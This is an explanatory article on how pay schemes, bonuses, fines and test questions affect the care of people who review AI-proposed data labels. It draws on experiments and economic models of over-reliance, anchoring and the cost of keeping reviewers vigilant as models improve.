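# Paying people to check AI-generated labels: how incentives affect accuracy and care

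## What reviewers of AI-generated labels do and how their work is scored

Data annotation means attaching labels to raw material, such as a sentiment to a restaurant review, a category to a photograph, or a figure to a table in a company report. The labels are used to train machine-learning models or to measure how well they perform. People used to supply most labels from scratch. Now a large language model (LLM) or another AI system often proposes the label and a person checks it. *DALL* (2026), a paper on a labelling system, describes this as a move from generating labels to validating and correcting them.

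How carefully reviewers check labels depends partly on their incentives. Checking takes time and attention, most of the proposed labels are usually right, and employers can rarely tell whether someone who clicked "accept" read the item first. Employers therefore try to encourage care with bonuses, penalties, hidden tests and time rules. Much of the research on such payments comes from online piecework and behavioural economics with no AI involved, and it is unclear how far the results apply to reviewers who are already shown an answer.

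### From model label to dataset

A model first labels a batch of items. The reviewer sees each item with its model label, also known as a pre-annotation, decides whether the label is right, and accepts or replaces it. The final label then enters a training set or an evaluation set. In the experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), for example, the reviewer sees a company's table of greenhouse-gas emissions, reads the value that "the AI" took from it, and clicks "Correct" or "Incorrect".

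Often the corrected labels train the next version of the same model. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) follows this process over nine rounds for a program that analyses the grammar of medieval Latin documents. The share of words whose label the annotator changed fell from 54.3% to between 14% and 18%, and the time per sentence fell from 2.57 minutes to 0.50. The model's accuracy rose over the same rounds, so the improvement was real. The falling correction rate alone would not have shown this, because a reviewer who is losing interest also changes fewer labels.

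Some teams change which items people see, or when they see the model's label. According to *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), in the most common arrangement the model labels everything and a confidence score determines which items go to a person. The system in that paper shows people two conflicting model outputs instead of one suggestion. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring speakers' attributes from text, annotators saw the model's output only after they had committed to their own answer.

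### Who does the reviewing, and why employers want it

Reviewers range from students to licensed professionals. *CitiLink-Minutes* (Campos et al., 2026) describes a corpus of council minutes that four linguistics students annotated and a curator validated. For experiments, academic researchers mostly recruit from crowd-work sites such as Prolific. AI companies buy the work through intermediaries such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier, whose contractors evaluate, correct or generate data for models (bianet, *Humans in the machine*). *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable* (Dias, 2026) reports on an investigation that found at least 30 data-work platforms serving five large technology companies.

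Some reviewers correct a model's work as well as judge it. In the essay *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, circe describes a friend, a mathematics student, who reads a model's chain of reasoning, marks the first incorrect line and writes the correct step. The model then tries again from that step.

The usual reason for starting from a model label is speed. Hellwig, Fehle and colleagues (2026), in *AnnoABSA*, had eight experienced annotators mark opinions in restaurant reviews on two separate days, once with model suggestions and once without. They averaged 24.2 seconds per item with suggestions and 34.8 without, a saving of about 30%. The experiment did not test the quality of the labels. Campos et al. report saving roughly two hours per document on one layer of the work. Another reason is that experts are scarce. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, found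 that having non-experts review model labels could greatly reduce the need for domain experts, even on specialised material.

The time saving is not guaranteed. *Evaluating the Impact of LLM-Assisted Annotation in a Perspectivized Setting* (2025) reports only a small saving in a test on FrameNet, a scheme for marking the roles words play in a described situation. Annotators kept part of the model's proposal and improved it in about 65% of cases, and started afresh in 17.5%, so they still had to do most of the thinking.

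### Two mistakes and a misleading score

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistakes. A *missed error* is a wrong model label that the reviewer accepts, and a *needless correction* is a correct model label that the reviewer rejects or changes. Beck and colleagues call these undercorrection and overcorrection. They measure missed errors as a share of the wrong model labels and needless corrections as a share of the correct ones.

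The separate bases matter because the groups of right and wrong labels differ so much in size. If a model produces 1,000 labels with an error rate (*p*) of 5%, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. The table compares three invented reviewers of these labels, assuming that anyone who spots a wrong label also supplies the right one.

| Reviewer | Errors caught, of 50 | Right labels changed, of 950 | Final labels right | Accuracy |
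|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 950 | 95.0% |
| Careful | 40 | 10 | 980 | 98.0% |
| Suspicious | 45 | 60 | 935 | 93.5% |

The reviewer who accepts everything has done no work and still scores 95%. The suspicious reviewer has caught nine errors in ten and leaves the dataset worse than it was. In general:

accuracy = 1 − *p* × (missed-error rate) − (1 − *p*) × (needless-correction rate)

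With *p* at 5%, going from catching no errors to catching all of them adds five percentage points to overall accuracy, and at 1% it adds one. The better the model gets, the less an employer can learn about a reviewer from overall accuracy. The detection probability (*q*), the chance that a reviewer who checks a wrong label notices the error, is more informative. It is 0.8 for the careful reviewer in the table, if that reviewer checks every item. To measure *q*, an employer has to look at labels the model got wrong, and a random audit contains few of them. In 100 audited labels from each person, the employer should expect five mistakes from the reviewer who accepts everything and two from the careful one. In roughly one such comparison in six, the reviewer who accepts everything will look at least as good as the careful one by chance.

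Where nobody knows the right answers, reviewers' work is commonly scored by how often they agree with each other. But two reviewers who accept the same wrong suggestion also agree, so Beck and colleagues warn that agreement may overstate quality. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's emotion labels, then worked without seeing them. Agreement dropped slightly and the work took about 50% longer, so the team went back to having annotators verify and correct the model's labels. The higher agreement may have come from better labels or from both annotators relying on the same suggestion, and the figures cannot distinguish the two.

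Missed errors also don't cancel out across a dataset. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) compared three models on six social-science tasks and found that some avoided harmful labels while others applied them too freely. In a task on political stance, all three labelled strong positions as more neutral than they were. If a reviewer misses such errors, the model's bias stays in the dataset and skews any count based on it, such as the number of hateful posts.

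### Why reviewers drift towards the suggestion

Psychologists call the influence of a first answer on later judgement *anchoring*, and it is especially strong when the answer is plausible. A reviewer who sees "neutral" beside a sentence starts looking for reasons why it might be neutral. Accepting the label also saves effort, because it takes one click, while objecting means finding a fault and often supplying a replacement. Trust in machines, or automation bias, also favours acceptance, because people assume that the system is competent, or at least that an odd-looking label must follow some logic they have not grasped.

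Following the model's suggestion is often sensible, because deferring improves the data when the model is right more often than the reviewer would be alone. *Over-reliance* means accepting the model's answer where the reviewer's own judgement would have been better. Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. An incentive that only makes reviewers object more often will therefore help in some settings and do harm in others.

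*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers, clearly shows that suggested labels influence the labels people choose. The workers read excerpts from community conversations about COVID-19 in New York and ticked whichever of 20 themes applied, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on health decisions. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. One group worked unaided. Others saw themes suggested by GPT-4, either as plain text, as text attributed to AI, or as options already highlighted on the form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

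Workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions averaged between 66 and 79 seconds per excerpt, compared with 54 for unaided workers, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers. Majorities who saw the themes GPT-4 proposed chose 81% to 87% of them, compared with 40% for the unaided majority. The unaided crowd found the theme "Basing decisions on data" in 4 excerpts, while workers who saw the text suggestions found it in 19. Ranking people's reasons for vaccination would therefore give different results with the aided labels than with the unaided ones.

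The shift also raised the models' scores. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels it finds. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 when scored against the unaided crowd's labels and 0.79 when scored against those of the crowd that had seen its suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

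It is harder to tell whether the assisted labels were worse, because these themes have no agreed right answers and the model may have pointed out some that tired readers had overlooked. Either way, the F1 scores are circular, because the model's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against. Careless clicking does not seem to be the main explanation. Workers took no less time with suggestions, and they failed checks of basic understanding about as often with them as without (11.6% overall). They earned a flat rate of $12 an hour, so the experiment provides no evidence about the effects of other forms of pay.

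A task with a known right answer tests reviewers more precisely. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, randomly assigned 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10. Some teachers received work that deserved an 8 and others received work that deserved a 2, so the mark was always wrong. A checklist stated which of the student's five answers were correct. Half the teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and half read that an AI system had. The researchers had written the marks themselves, so only the stated source differed between the two groups.

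When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if they believed the mark came from a colleague and 1.58 points if they believed it came from an AI. Adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, its supposed source made no statistically detectable difference. The error was only three points and the checklist revealed the right grade, yet a good part of the error remained after review in every group.

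The reason for the asymmetry is less certain. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of it to how able and responsible the grader seemed, but they asked about those impressions after the teachers had graded. They also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both cases, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the AI label raised perceived ability in the harsh one. On average, teachers said they were unwilling to let AI grade, but it seems clear that this scepticism offered little protection against its mistakes. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The only incentive was a €0.50 donation to charity for each completed survey, however well the teacher graded.

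### What pay can and cannot change

*Base pay* is what a reviewer earns per hour or per item, regardless of accuracy. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* cites figures compiled by Mercor of $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and $75 to $200 for licensed experts, while Dias puts the average for data work in Brazil below $2. A *bonus* is extra pay that depends on results, and an accuracy bonus depends on how many final labels are right. A *test question* is an item whose answer the employer already knows, mixed in with the others to measure the reviewer. A planted error is a test question that deliberately shows a wrong model label. A *time limit* caps how long a reviewer may spend on an item, or how much of that time is paid. One contractor told bianet that a client had sharply cut the time per task and withheld pay for work that ran over.

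Such terms can plausibly change how much effort a reviewer makes, and more effort can reduce both kinds of mistake, because a person who reads the item properly can better tell a wrong label from a right one. They can also change how sure a reviewer must be before overruling the model, which trades one kind of mistake for the other. A payment for every correction would make the careful reviewer in the table more like the suspicious one, catching more errors but spoiling more good labels. Pay also affects who takes the job. circe's friend answered an advertisement for $50 an hour and found that half the assigned tasks, those that involved reviewing other people's prompts, paid $25, which might well have led someone with better options to leave.

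A bonus mostly cannot improve reviewers' skill, at least in the short run. In the greenhouse-gas experiment, reviewers corrected 82% of misspelt figures but only 31% of the errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A reviewer who does not know the rule will not find the error by looking longer. Unclear instructions are a separate obstacle that payment cannot remove. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) reports on annotators who trained for a semester to label evaluative language and still agreed too little for their labels to be reliable, partly because the guidelines never stated whether to mark implicit evaluations, explicit ones or both.

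## Why accepting the model's label can be the best-paid choice

When an employer cannot see how much effort a worker makes, economists call the situation a *principal-agent problem*. The employer can pay only for results, and the worker chooses the level of effort that leaves them best off. In label review, workers may earn the most by accepting the model's labels without checking them.

### The acceptance threshold

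Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, set out the choice for a single item. The reviewer can accept the model's label, which takes no effort, or work out the answer alone, which has an effort cost *c*. A right final label earns the reward *R* and a wrong one costs the penalty *L*. If P_AI is the chance that the model's label is right, and P_H the chance that the person's own answer would be, the reviewer can expect:

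- from accepting: P_AI × R − (1 − P_AI) × L
- from working it out: P_H × R − (1 − P_H) × L − c

Accepting pays at least as well whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − c/(R + L)

If no effort were involved, the reviewer would accept only labels at least as likely to be right as their own answer. The term c/(R + L) lowers that threshold, so the reviewer also accepts some labels that are less likely to be right than their own answer.

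The baseline group in Holstein and colleagues' experiment earned 6 pence for each correctly classified image and lost nothing for mistakes. Suppose a reviewer values the effort of working out an answer at 1 penny and their own answers are right 90% of the time. Then c/(R + L) is one sixth, or 16.7 percentage points, and the reviewer should accept any label that is at least 73.3% likely to be right. At 73.3%, both choices are worth 4.4 pence. Accepting a label that is 80% likely to be right is worth 4.8 pence, so the reviewer accepts it even though their own answer would be more likely to be right.

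This is over-reliance, even though the reviewer has misjudged nothing. Holstein and colleagues conclude that the remedy is to change the payment, not to train people or explain the AI better. That goes a little too far, since training that makes the work quicker also lowers *c*. But they are right that information alone cannot close the gap, because the reviewer in the example already knows every number. Doubling the reward to 12 pence halves the gap to 8.3 points and raises the threshold to 81.7%. No finite reward removes the gap, so they add a separate bonus for answering independently.

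The gap matters more when a correct label is worth more to the employer. If a correct label is worth 6 pence, a reviewer who accepts the 80% label gives up 0.6 pence of expected quality to save a penny of effort, which is a sensible trade. If it is worth 50 pence, the same decision loses 5 pence of expected quality to save the same penny. The problem arises when the employer pays the reviewer much less for accuracy than accuracy is worth.

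### What a better model does to the price of a check

Reviewers rarely work out an answer from nothing. More often they read the item with the model's label in view and look for a fault. Such a check changes the final label only if the model was wrong, which has probability *p*, and the reviewer notices, which has probability *q*. If checking never spoils a right label and there is no penalty, it adds p × q × R to the reviewer's expected pay. It is worth the effort only if

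p × q × R ≥ c

Now suppose that each check takes effort the worker values at 2 pence, and that checking catches 80% of errors. The table shows the smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile, and what an employer would then pay for 1,000 labels.

| Model's error rate | Reward needed per right label | Total rewards, 1,000 labels | Errors caught, on average | Rewards per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
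| 10% | £0.25 | £245 | 80 | about £3 |
| 1% | £2.50 | £2,495 | 8 | about £312 |
| 0.1% | £25 | £24,995 | 0.8 | about £31,000 |

The effort of checking 1,000 labels is worth £20 in every row. Nearly all the remaining money is for labels the model had already got right, because the employer pays for correct labels and can't pay only for the reviewer's contribution to them. Spot checks don't reduce these payments, because an employer who audits one label in ten, and pays only on those, has to offer ten times as much for each.

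Economists call pay beyond what is needed to compensate a worker for their effort a *rent*. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same effect in a model of investment projects where people and AI do different parts of the work. A better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even when the worker shirks, which raises the worker's rent.

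Some of the decline in checking is efficient. With the 0.1% model, each error caught takes £25 of effort, so checking is not worthwhile if a wrong label does less than £25 of damage. The incentive problem concerns more damaging errors. An error that does £100 of damage is worth £25 of effort to catch, but no employer would pay £31,000 in rewards to catch it.

### The human-AI contracting paradox

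Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the *human-AI contracting paradox* in a 2025 paper. They argue that when errors are rare, paying people to stay vigilant is expensive, so an employer may turn down a combination of person and AI that would have produced the best work. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, they expect rational employers to respond by limiting or delaying their use of advanced AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

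In the example above, choosing the worse model would make the final labels less accurate. A reviewer who checks every label from the 10% model still leaves 2% of the final labels wrong, whereas the 1% model leaves 1% wrong with no reviewer. That choice makes sense only when reviewers who check catch almost every error. If *q* were 1, either model plus a reviewer would give a perfect dataset, and the reward would have to be 20 pence per label with the 10% model and £2 with the 1% model.

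Some evidence suggests that people pay more attention to a weaker system. Collins, in *Human-AI collaboration*, describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened résumés with AI recommendations of differing quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the weaker AI, which was right 75% of the time, were more alert and independent. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study by Guan and colleagues in which the most accurate machine does not necessarily give the best joint result. Neither finding is about checking data labels, where *q* varies widely between kinds of error.

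A more promising idea in the Wharton summary is to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. This could greatly reduce what the employer pays. Suppose the model with a 1% error rate makes ten errors in 1,000 labels. If the errors could be anywhere, the employer needs to offer £2.50 on every label, or £2,495 in all. If all ten fall within an identifiable group of 100 labels, the error rate in that group is 10%, a reward of 25 pence is enough, and the total is £24.50. The model is equally accurate in both cases, so the saving comes from knowing which labels to check. In practice, some errors would fall outside the group and go unchecked.

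### Two impossibility theorems

The contracting paradox arises under simple payment schemes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves two theorems that limit how far a more complex bonus can help an employer escape it. In the paper's model, the reviewer chooses how much effort to give each item. Each increase in effort is harder on the reviewer than the last and catches fewer additional errors, although full effort catches them all. The employer cannot see the effort and pays according to which final labels are right.

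One theorem deals with *linear* pay, such as a fixed sum for every right label or for every right label in a random audit. It assumes that the reviewer values each extra pound equally. To keep effort above some chosen minimum, expected pay must satisfy

E[W] ≥ C/p

Here *W* is the payment for an item and E[W] is its expected value. *C* is a positive constant that depends on the minimum effort the employer wants. As in the table, effort affects the result only in the fraction *p* of cases where the model is wrong, so the reward has to grow as that fraction shrinks. Dividing the error rate by ten multiplies the minimum payment by ten. Yin and colleagues treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of this theorem.

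The more general theorem covers any payment rule that depends only on accuracy and never pays less for more right labels. That includes tiered rates, bonuses for reaching a target and, on Yin and colleagues' account, pay for agreeing with other independent reviewers. It also includes ordinary test questions, because the model gets most of those right too. The bound is

E[W] ≥ μ⁻¹(C × log(1/p))

The function μ converts an amount of money into its value to the reviewer, which allows for people who value an extra pound less the more they have. Its inverse, μ⁻¹, converts that value back into money. The natural logarithm is written log, and *C* is again a positive constant set by the minimum effort.

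As the model improves, careless work becomes almost as accurate as careful work, with both close to 100%. To keep motivating the reviewer, the payment rule has to reward each small gain in accuracy more steeply. In Yin and colleagues' proof, the value of the payment must rise by at least a fixed amount each time the share of wrong final labels halves. That share can keep halving indefinitely, so the payment has no upper limit.

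As the error rate p falls, the general bound rises much more slowly than the linear one. When p falls from 10% to 0.1%, 1/p grows a hundredfold, but log(1/p) only triples, from 2.3 to 6.9. For a reviewer who values every pound equally, the minimum payment therefore triples. Both results are lower bounds, and neither gives a price at which some scheme is sure to work.

The general theorem doesn't cover every accuracy-based scheme, because its proof requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every possible error rate. An employer who changes the rule as the model improves can do better, at least on paper. Suppose the employer pays £4.42 for a batch of 100 labels if every final label is right, and nothing otherwise. With the 1% model, a reviewer who checks everything has an 82% chance of the prize, and one who checks nothing has a 37% chance. Checking everything therefore raises the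 reviewer's expected pay by £2, which equals the value of the effort it takes. The expected payment is about 3.6 pence per label, compared with £2.50 per label under the linear scheme. For the 0.1% model, a batch of 1,000 labels with roughly ten times the prize costs about the same per label.

This scheme would be hard to run. The employer would need to know the right answer to every item in the batch, and would then have little need for a reviewer. Almost one in five careful reviewers would earn nothing, and anyone who suspected they had already missed an error would have little reason to continue. The theorem does rule out a bonus that an employer can set once and leave unchanged as the model improves. Yin and colleagues instead propose planting errors, so that the reviewer sees wrong labels at a rate the employer controls.

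### Fines and the limit on negative pay

Both theorems assume that the payment for an item can never fall below zero. Without that assumption the problem is cheap to solve. When there is a penalty, checking is worthwhile if

p × q × (R + L) ≥ c

A £1 penalty motivates the reviewer as much as a £1 reward. But rewards cost the employer much more, because they are paid on nearly every label, while penalties apply to very few.

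With the 1% model, an employer could pay 2.5 pence per label, give no reward for right labels, and fine the reviewer £2.50 for each wrong final label. A reviewer who checks everything can expect fines of 0.5 pence per label and puts in effort worth 2 pence, so the base pay just covers both. A reviewer who checks nothing can expect fines of 2.5 pence, which take all the base pay. Both choices leave the reviewer with zero net gain, so a slightly larger fine makes checking the better choice. When the reviewer checks, the employer's net cost is 2 pence per label, compared with £2.50 with rewards alone. With the 0.1% model the fine has to be £25, but missed errors are ten times rarer, so the net cost is still 2 pence.

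These fines are hard to collect. After 100 labels the reviewer has earned £2.50, while the fine for one missed error is £2.50 with the 1% model and £25 with the 0.1% model. An annotator with £2.50 in a platform account can lose no more than that, a restriction that economists call *limited liability*. If the reviewer knows that the employer cannot collect more than £2.50, threatening a £25 fine has no extra effect, and checking a label from the 0.1% model saves the reviewer 0.2 pence in expected fines but takes effort worth 2 pence.

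Employers can raise the limit by holding back pay until a large job is finished. The batch prize above is cheap because it also puts the earnings from many labels, in that case a hundred, at stake together. But the better the model is, the more work the reviewer has to do before being paid, and a person who can find other work may well refuse.

Large fines also require an answer key that is more reliable than the reviewers. A careful reviewer of the 0.1% model leaves two wrong labels in 10,000. If the employer's key is wrong on ten in 10,000, most of the fines will fall on reviewers who were right. At £25 per fine, a reviewer who got every label right would lose an average of 2.5 pence per label, which is all of the base pay.

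### What reviewers know and what they care about

Yin and colleagues assume that reviewers know the model's error rate and how much effort improves their chance of catching an error. Holstein and colleagues assume that reviewers see a trustworthy confidence score for each label. But many reviewers have to guess these things. Someone who reads 100 labels from the model with a 1% error rate has a 37% chance of seeing no errors, and someone who has stopped reading learns nothing more about how often the model is wrong.

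The reviewer's decision depends on their belief about *p*. A person who thinks the 1% model is wrong one time in ten will check for 25 pence per right label, while a person who thinks it is wrong one time in a thousand will want £25. New reviewers therefore seem likely to be more careful than the formula predicts, and some are likely to become less careful than it predicts after a long run of good labels. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* centres its model on this kind of misjudgement. In that model, whether a more capable AI improves the joint result depends on how workers' beliefs about it change their effort.

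The assumption that people care only about money and effort is plainly false as a description of real people. Under flat pay, *R* and *L* are both zero, so the formula predicts that nobody will check anything. Yet the crowd workers in the COVID-19 experiment did not hurry when they saw suggestions, and the Greek teachers removed about half of the error in a mark that was too harsh. Neither group was paid extra for accuracy.

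Other motives can still weaken as the model improves. Satisfaction at a correct final label acts like an addition to *R*, and as *p* falls, a check is less likely to produce that satisfaction, just as it is less likely to earn a bonus. Interest in the material, or discomfort at approving something unread, acts more like a reduction in *c* and may not fade. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative takes the view that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. This is a prediction from the theory, and how far it holds probably varies between a radiologist and someone labelling images for very low pay.

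### What people did when the AI was confident

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, ran an incentivised online fact-checking experiment to test how people respond to AI predictions. Participants judged whether statements were true or false, and the researchers checked their answers against a database of statements whose truth was already established. GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers first measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence. They used the results to predict the accuracy of five ways of dividing the work, then tested those predictions in a second stage. All five predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy.

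Participants put in less effort when the AI was confident, as the theory predicts, but this had only a small effect on the quality of the information they brought to the decision. The effect was too small to justify hiding the AI's confidence from them, which some earlier research had recommended to keep people working.

The participants also did not always follow the AI. When it was confident, they were significantly less accurate than they would have been if they had simply followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence, because people gave roughly the right weight to the AI's prediction but too much to their own information. The researchers estimate that errors in combining the two accounted for at least 7.7% of the wrong answers.

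A payment that only made such people overrule the AI more often would have lowered their accuracy. The threshold formula misses this because it assumes that reviewers know how good their own judgement is. If the person in the first example believed their answers were right 99% of the time, the threshold would rise from 73.3% to 82.3%, and they would accept fewer labels than their real ability justified at that rate of pay. Overconfidence makes reviewers accept fewer labels, while the effort of checking makes them accept more, and which effect is stronger may differ from task to task. The experiment compared ways of using the AI, not ways of paying people, so it cannot show how a larger reward would have changed the balance.

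The best arrangement in the experiment let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction on those uncertain cases added almost nothing. Agarwal and colleagues then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best design would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given level of AI confidence as they did in 2024. The participants also needed no training for the task, and specialists checking material in their own field might add more. For routine fact-checking like this, though, the employer's best response to the contracting paradox may be to stop paying for review.

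## Pay rates, piece rates and bonuses in crowd work without AI

In most experiments on how pay affects labelling, crowd workers labelled images or text without seeing a model's label. The results therefore show how much care people put into a short task, not how readily they overrule a suggestion. Nearly all the experiments took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where employers post small tasks at a fixed price and anyone who qualifies can do them. The employer approves or rejects each submission. Workers whose submissions are rejected earn nothing for the task and get a lower approval rating, which other employers use to decide who can do their tasks.

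### What each way of paying rewards

Suppose a reviewer earns 10 pence an item, a form of pay known as a *piece rate*. A reviewer who checks each item carefully for 48 seconds completes 75 items an hour and earns £7.50. One who glances at each item for 15 seconds completes 240 and earns £24. The extra 33 seconds of care cost the reviewer 22 pence they could have earned by glancing at other items. That lost income is part of the effort cost *c*, along with the tedium. Under hourly pay, the extra 33 seconds cost no income, but a reviewer who spends them daydreaming earns just as much.

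Paying for each right label still rewards rushing if there is always another item to do. Suppose a model has a 5% error rate, and a careful check catches 80% of the errors while a glance catches none. A reviewer who glances at 240 items in an hour produces 228 right labels, while one who carefully checks 75 produces 74. The reviewer who glances earns more, however large the reward per right label. An employer can avoid this by giving each reviewer a fixed batch, so that hurrying saves time but brings no extra items.

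Another option is to pay a bonus only to people whose accuracy passes a threshold. One more right answer can then earn the whole bonus for someone just below the threshold, but nothing extra for someone far above or below it. A *quota* sets a similar threshold for quantity by paying only for completed bundles of items, so a worker who stops after nine items in a bundle of ten gets nothing for those nine.

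Mao, Kamar and colleagues, in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, tested three kinds of payment on a task from Planet Hunters, a project in which volunteers look for planets around distant stars. A planet dims its star slightly when it passes in front, and workers marked any dips they saw on a graph of the star's brightness. Some graphs contained simulated dips, so the researchers knew the right answers for those graphs. Workers chose how many graphs to do, and none of the payments depended on accuracy.

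In a pilot, the researchers set rates that would have paid $4.80 an hour to someone who worked as the volunteers did. Workers paid per graph worked faster than the volunteers and earned $8.06 an hour. Those paid for each dip they marked made far more marks and earned $10.99 an hour. The researchers then lowered both piece rates to bring hourly earnings closer together and reran the experiment with 356 workers.

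| Payment | Earnings per hour | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph | Share of marks that were right | Share of dips found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cents a minute | $4.80 | 34.7 | 1.35 | 71.3% | 49.7% |
| 3.31 cents a graph | $5.58 | 21.4 | 1.38 | 66.0% | 45.4% |
| 1.97 cents a mark | $4.80 | 28.0 | 1.90 | 63.5% | 48.5% |

Workers on the per-minute rate spent 62% longer on each graph than those on the per-graph rate, and scored four or five percentage points higher on both measures of accuracy. Their work cost about 4.6 cents a graph, compared with 3.3 cents at the per-graph rate, or about 40% more. Whether the added accuracy is worth the extra money depends on what the labels are for.

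The workers paid per mark made about 40% more marks than the others but found no more of the dips than the per-minute group, so most of the additional marks were probably wrong. A reviewer paid per correction would also be tempted to make too many. Mao and colleagues point out that people may do this without being dishonest, because a person who gains from seeing a dip in an ambiguous graph may come to see one.

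None of the groups behaved as badly as purely self-interested workers would, but the researchers had prevented the worst behaviour by requiring at least five seconds per graph, allowing at most eight marks, and ending the session after three minutes of inactivity. Workers paid by the minute were inactive for 15% of the time, compared with about 10% in the other groups.

Piece rates can work well where poor work is easy to notice. Mao and colleagues cite Edward Lazear's study of Safelite, a car windscreen fitting company whose productivity rose 44% after it switched from hourly pay to piece rates. The company also had a policy that discouraged rushing. A customer is likely to notice a badly fitted windscreen, but a wrong label can go unnoticed in a dataset for years.

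In an early experiment on Mechanical Turk, Mason and Watts (2009) compared a piece rate with a quota, which pays workers only when they finish a bundle of tasks. Mao and colleagues report that workers on the quota put in more effort and completed more tasks. A quota is riskier for workers, though, because an interruption near the end of a bundle can cost them the pay for all the work they have done on it.

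### Why a higher rate can bring more work but not better work

Mason and Watts also varied the pay per task and let people do as many tasks as they liked. When the pay was higher, people did more tasks but did not do them any better. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, consider this unsurprising, because workers whose pay does not depend on quality gain more by doing each task just well enough and moving on to the next.

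Mason and Watts suggested an anchoring effect, in which workers took the offered price as a guide to what the work was worth. When asked afterwards what the task should have paid, workers named more than they had received, and those who had earned more named higher sums. If workers did anchor on the price, the better-paid ones did not feel especially well paid and had no particular reason to try harder.

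Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) studied pay alongside *intrinsic motivation*, the wish to do a task because it is interesting or worthwhile. They too found that higher pay did not improve quality. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) suggest that the tasks in that study were easy enough to do well even at low pay.

Yin, Chen and Sun tested whether the size of a performance-based bonus matters. Each worker did two tasks in a row, each paying 1 cent plus a possible bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. To earn the bonus, workers had to click a moving target more than 400 times in three minutes in one experiment, and find all five differences between two pictures in the other. When both tasks carried the same bonus, its size had no detectable effect on how well workers did or how long they spent.

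Changing the bonus between the two tasks did affect performance. When the bonus rose from 4 cents to 32, workers improved from the first task to the second by 49 more clicks, or 0.3 more differences, than people whose bonus stayed at 4. When it fell from 32 cents to 4, they lost 64 clicks, or 0.76 differences, relative to people whose bonus stayed at 32. The workers apparently took the first bonus as normal and judged the second against it.

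The effect may be smaller in ordinary work, where people can overlook a change in terms. The researchers explained each bonus just before the task it applied to, and dropped roughly one worker in five for misremembering afterwards whether the bonus had risen, fallen or stayed the same. Still, lowering rates partway through a project will probably reduce quality somewhat. circe's friend faced a similar cut when half the tasks turned out to pay less than the advertised rate.

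Ho and colleagues explain differently why the size of the bonus made no difference. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment, so workers may already have been giving full effort. This doesn't fit the second result very well, because if 4 cents had already produced full effort, a rise to 32 cents could not have produced more. Anchoring explains both results. However, everyone in the experiment was offered a bonus, so it cannot show whether 4 cents was better than nothing.

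### When a bonus improves the work

Ho and colleagues ran the most informative experiments, because they used several tasks and varied the payment in several ways. In the main experiment, 1,000 workers proofread an article of 500 to 700 words in which the researchers had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone earned a base payment of 50 cents. Some could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the mistakes that other workers found, some received the extra dollar regardless of how they did, and the rest were offered no bonus.

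Workers with the performance bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those without a bonus. The unconditional dollar also led to 1.3 more, but it cost more because everyone received it. Average pay was $1.50 with the unconditional dollar and $0.97 with the performance bonus. Each additional mistake found therefore cost about 77 cents with the unconditional dollar and 36 cents with the performance bonus. The evidence for both gains is fairly weak, because they only just passed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, in tests that looked only for improvements.

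The researchers then varied the target and the size of the bonus:

- **Target.** Asking for 25% or 75% of the mistakes that others found gave similar gains, although the one for 25% fell short of statistical significance. Asking for 100% gave no clear gain, possibly because some workers thought it was out of reach and gave up.
- **Wording.** A target of "5 typos" was almost the same as 25%, since there were 20 mistakes in all. Yet workers with the 25% target found 1.9 more. They did not know how many mistakes there were, so they may have thought they needed more than five.
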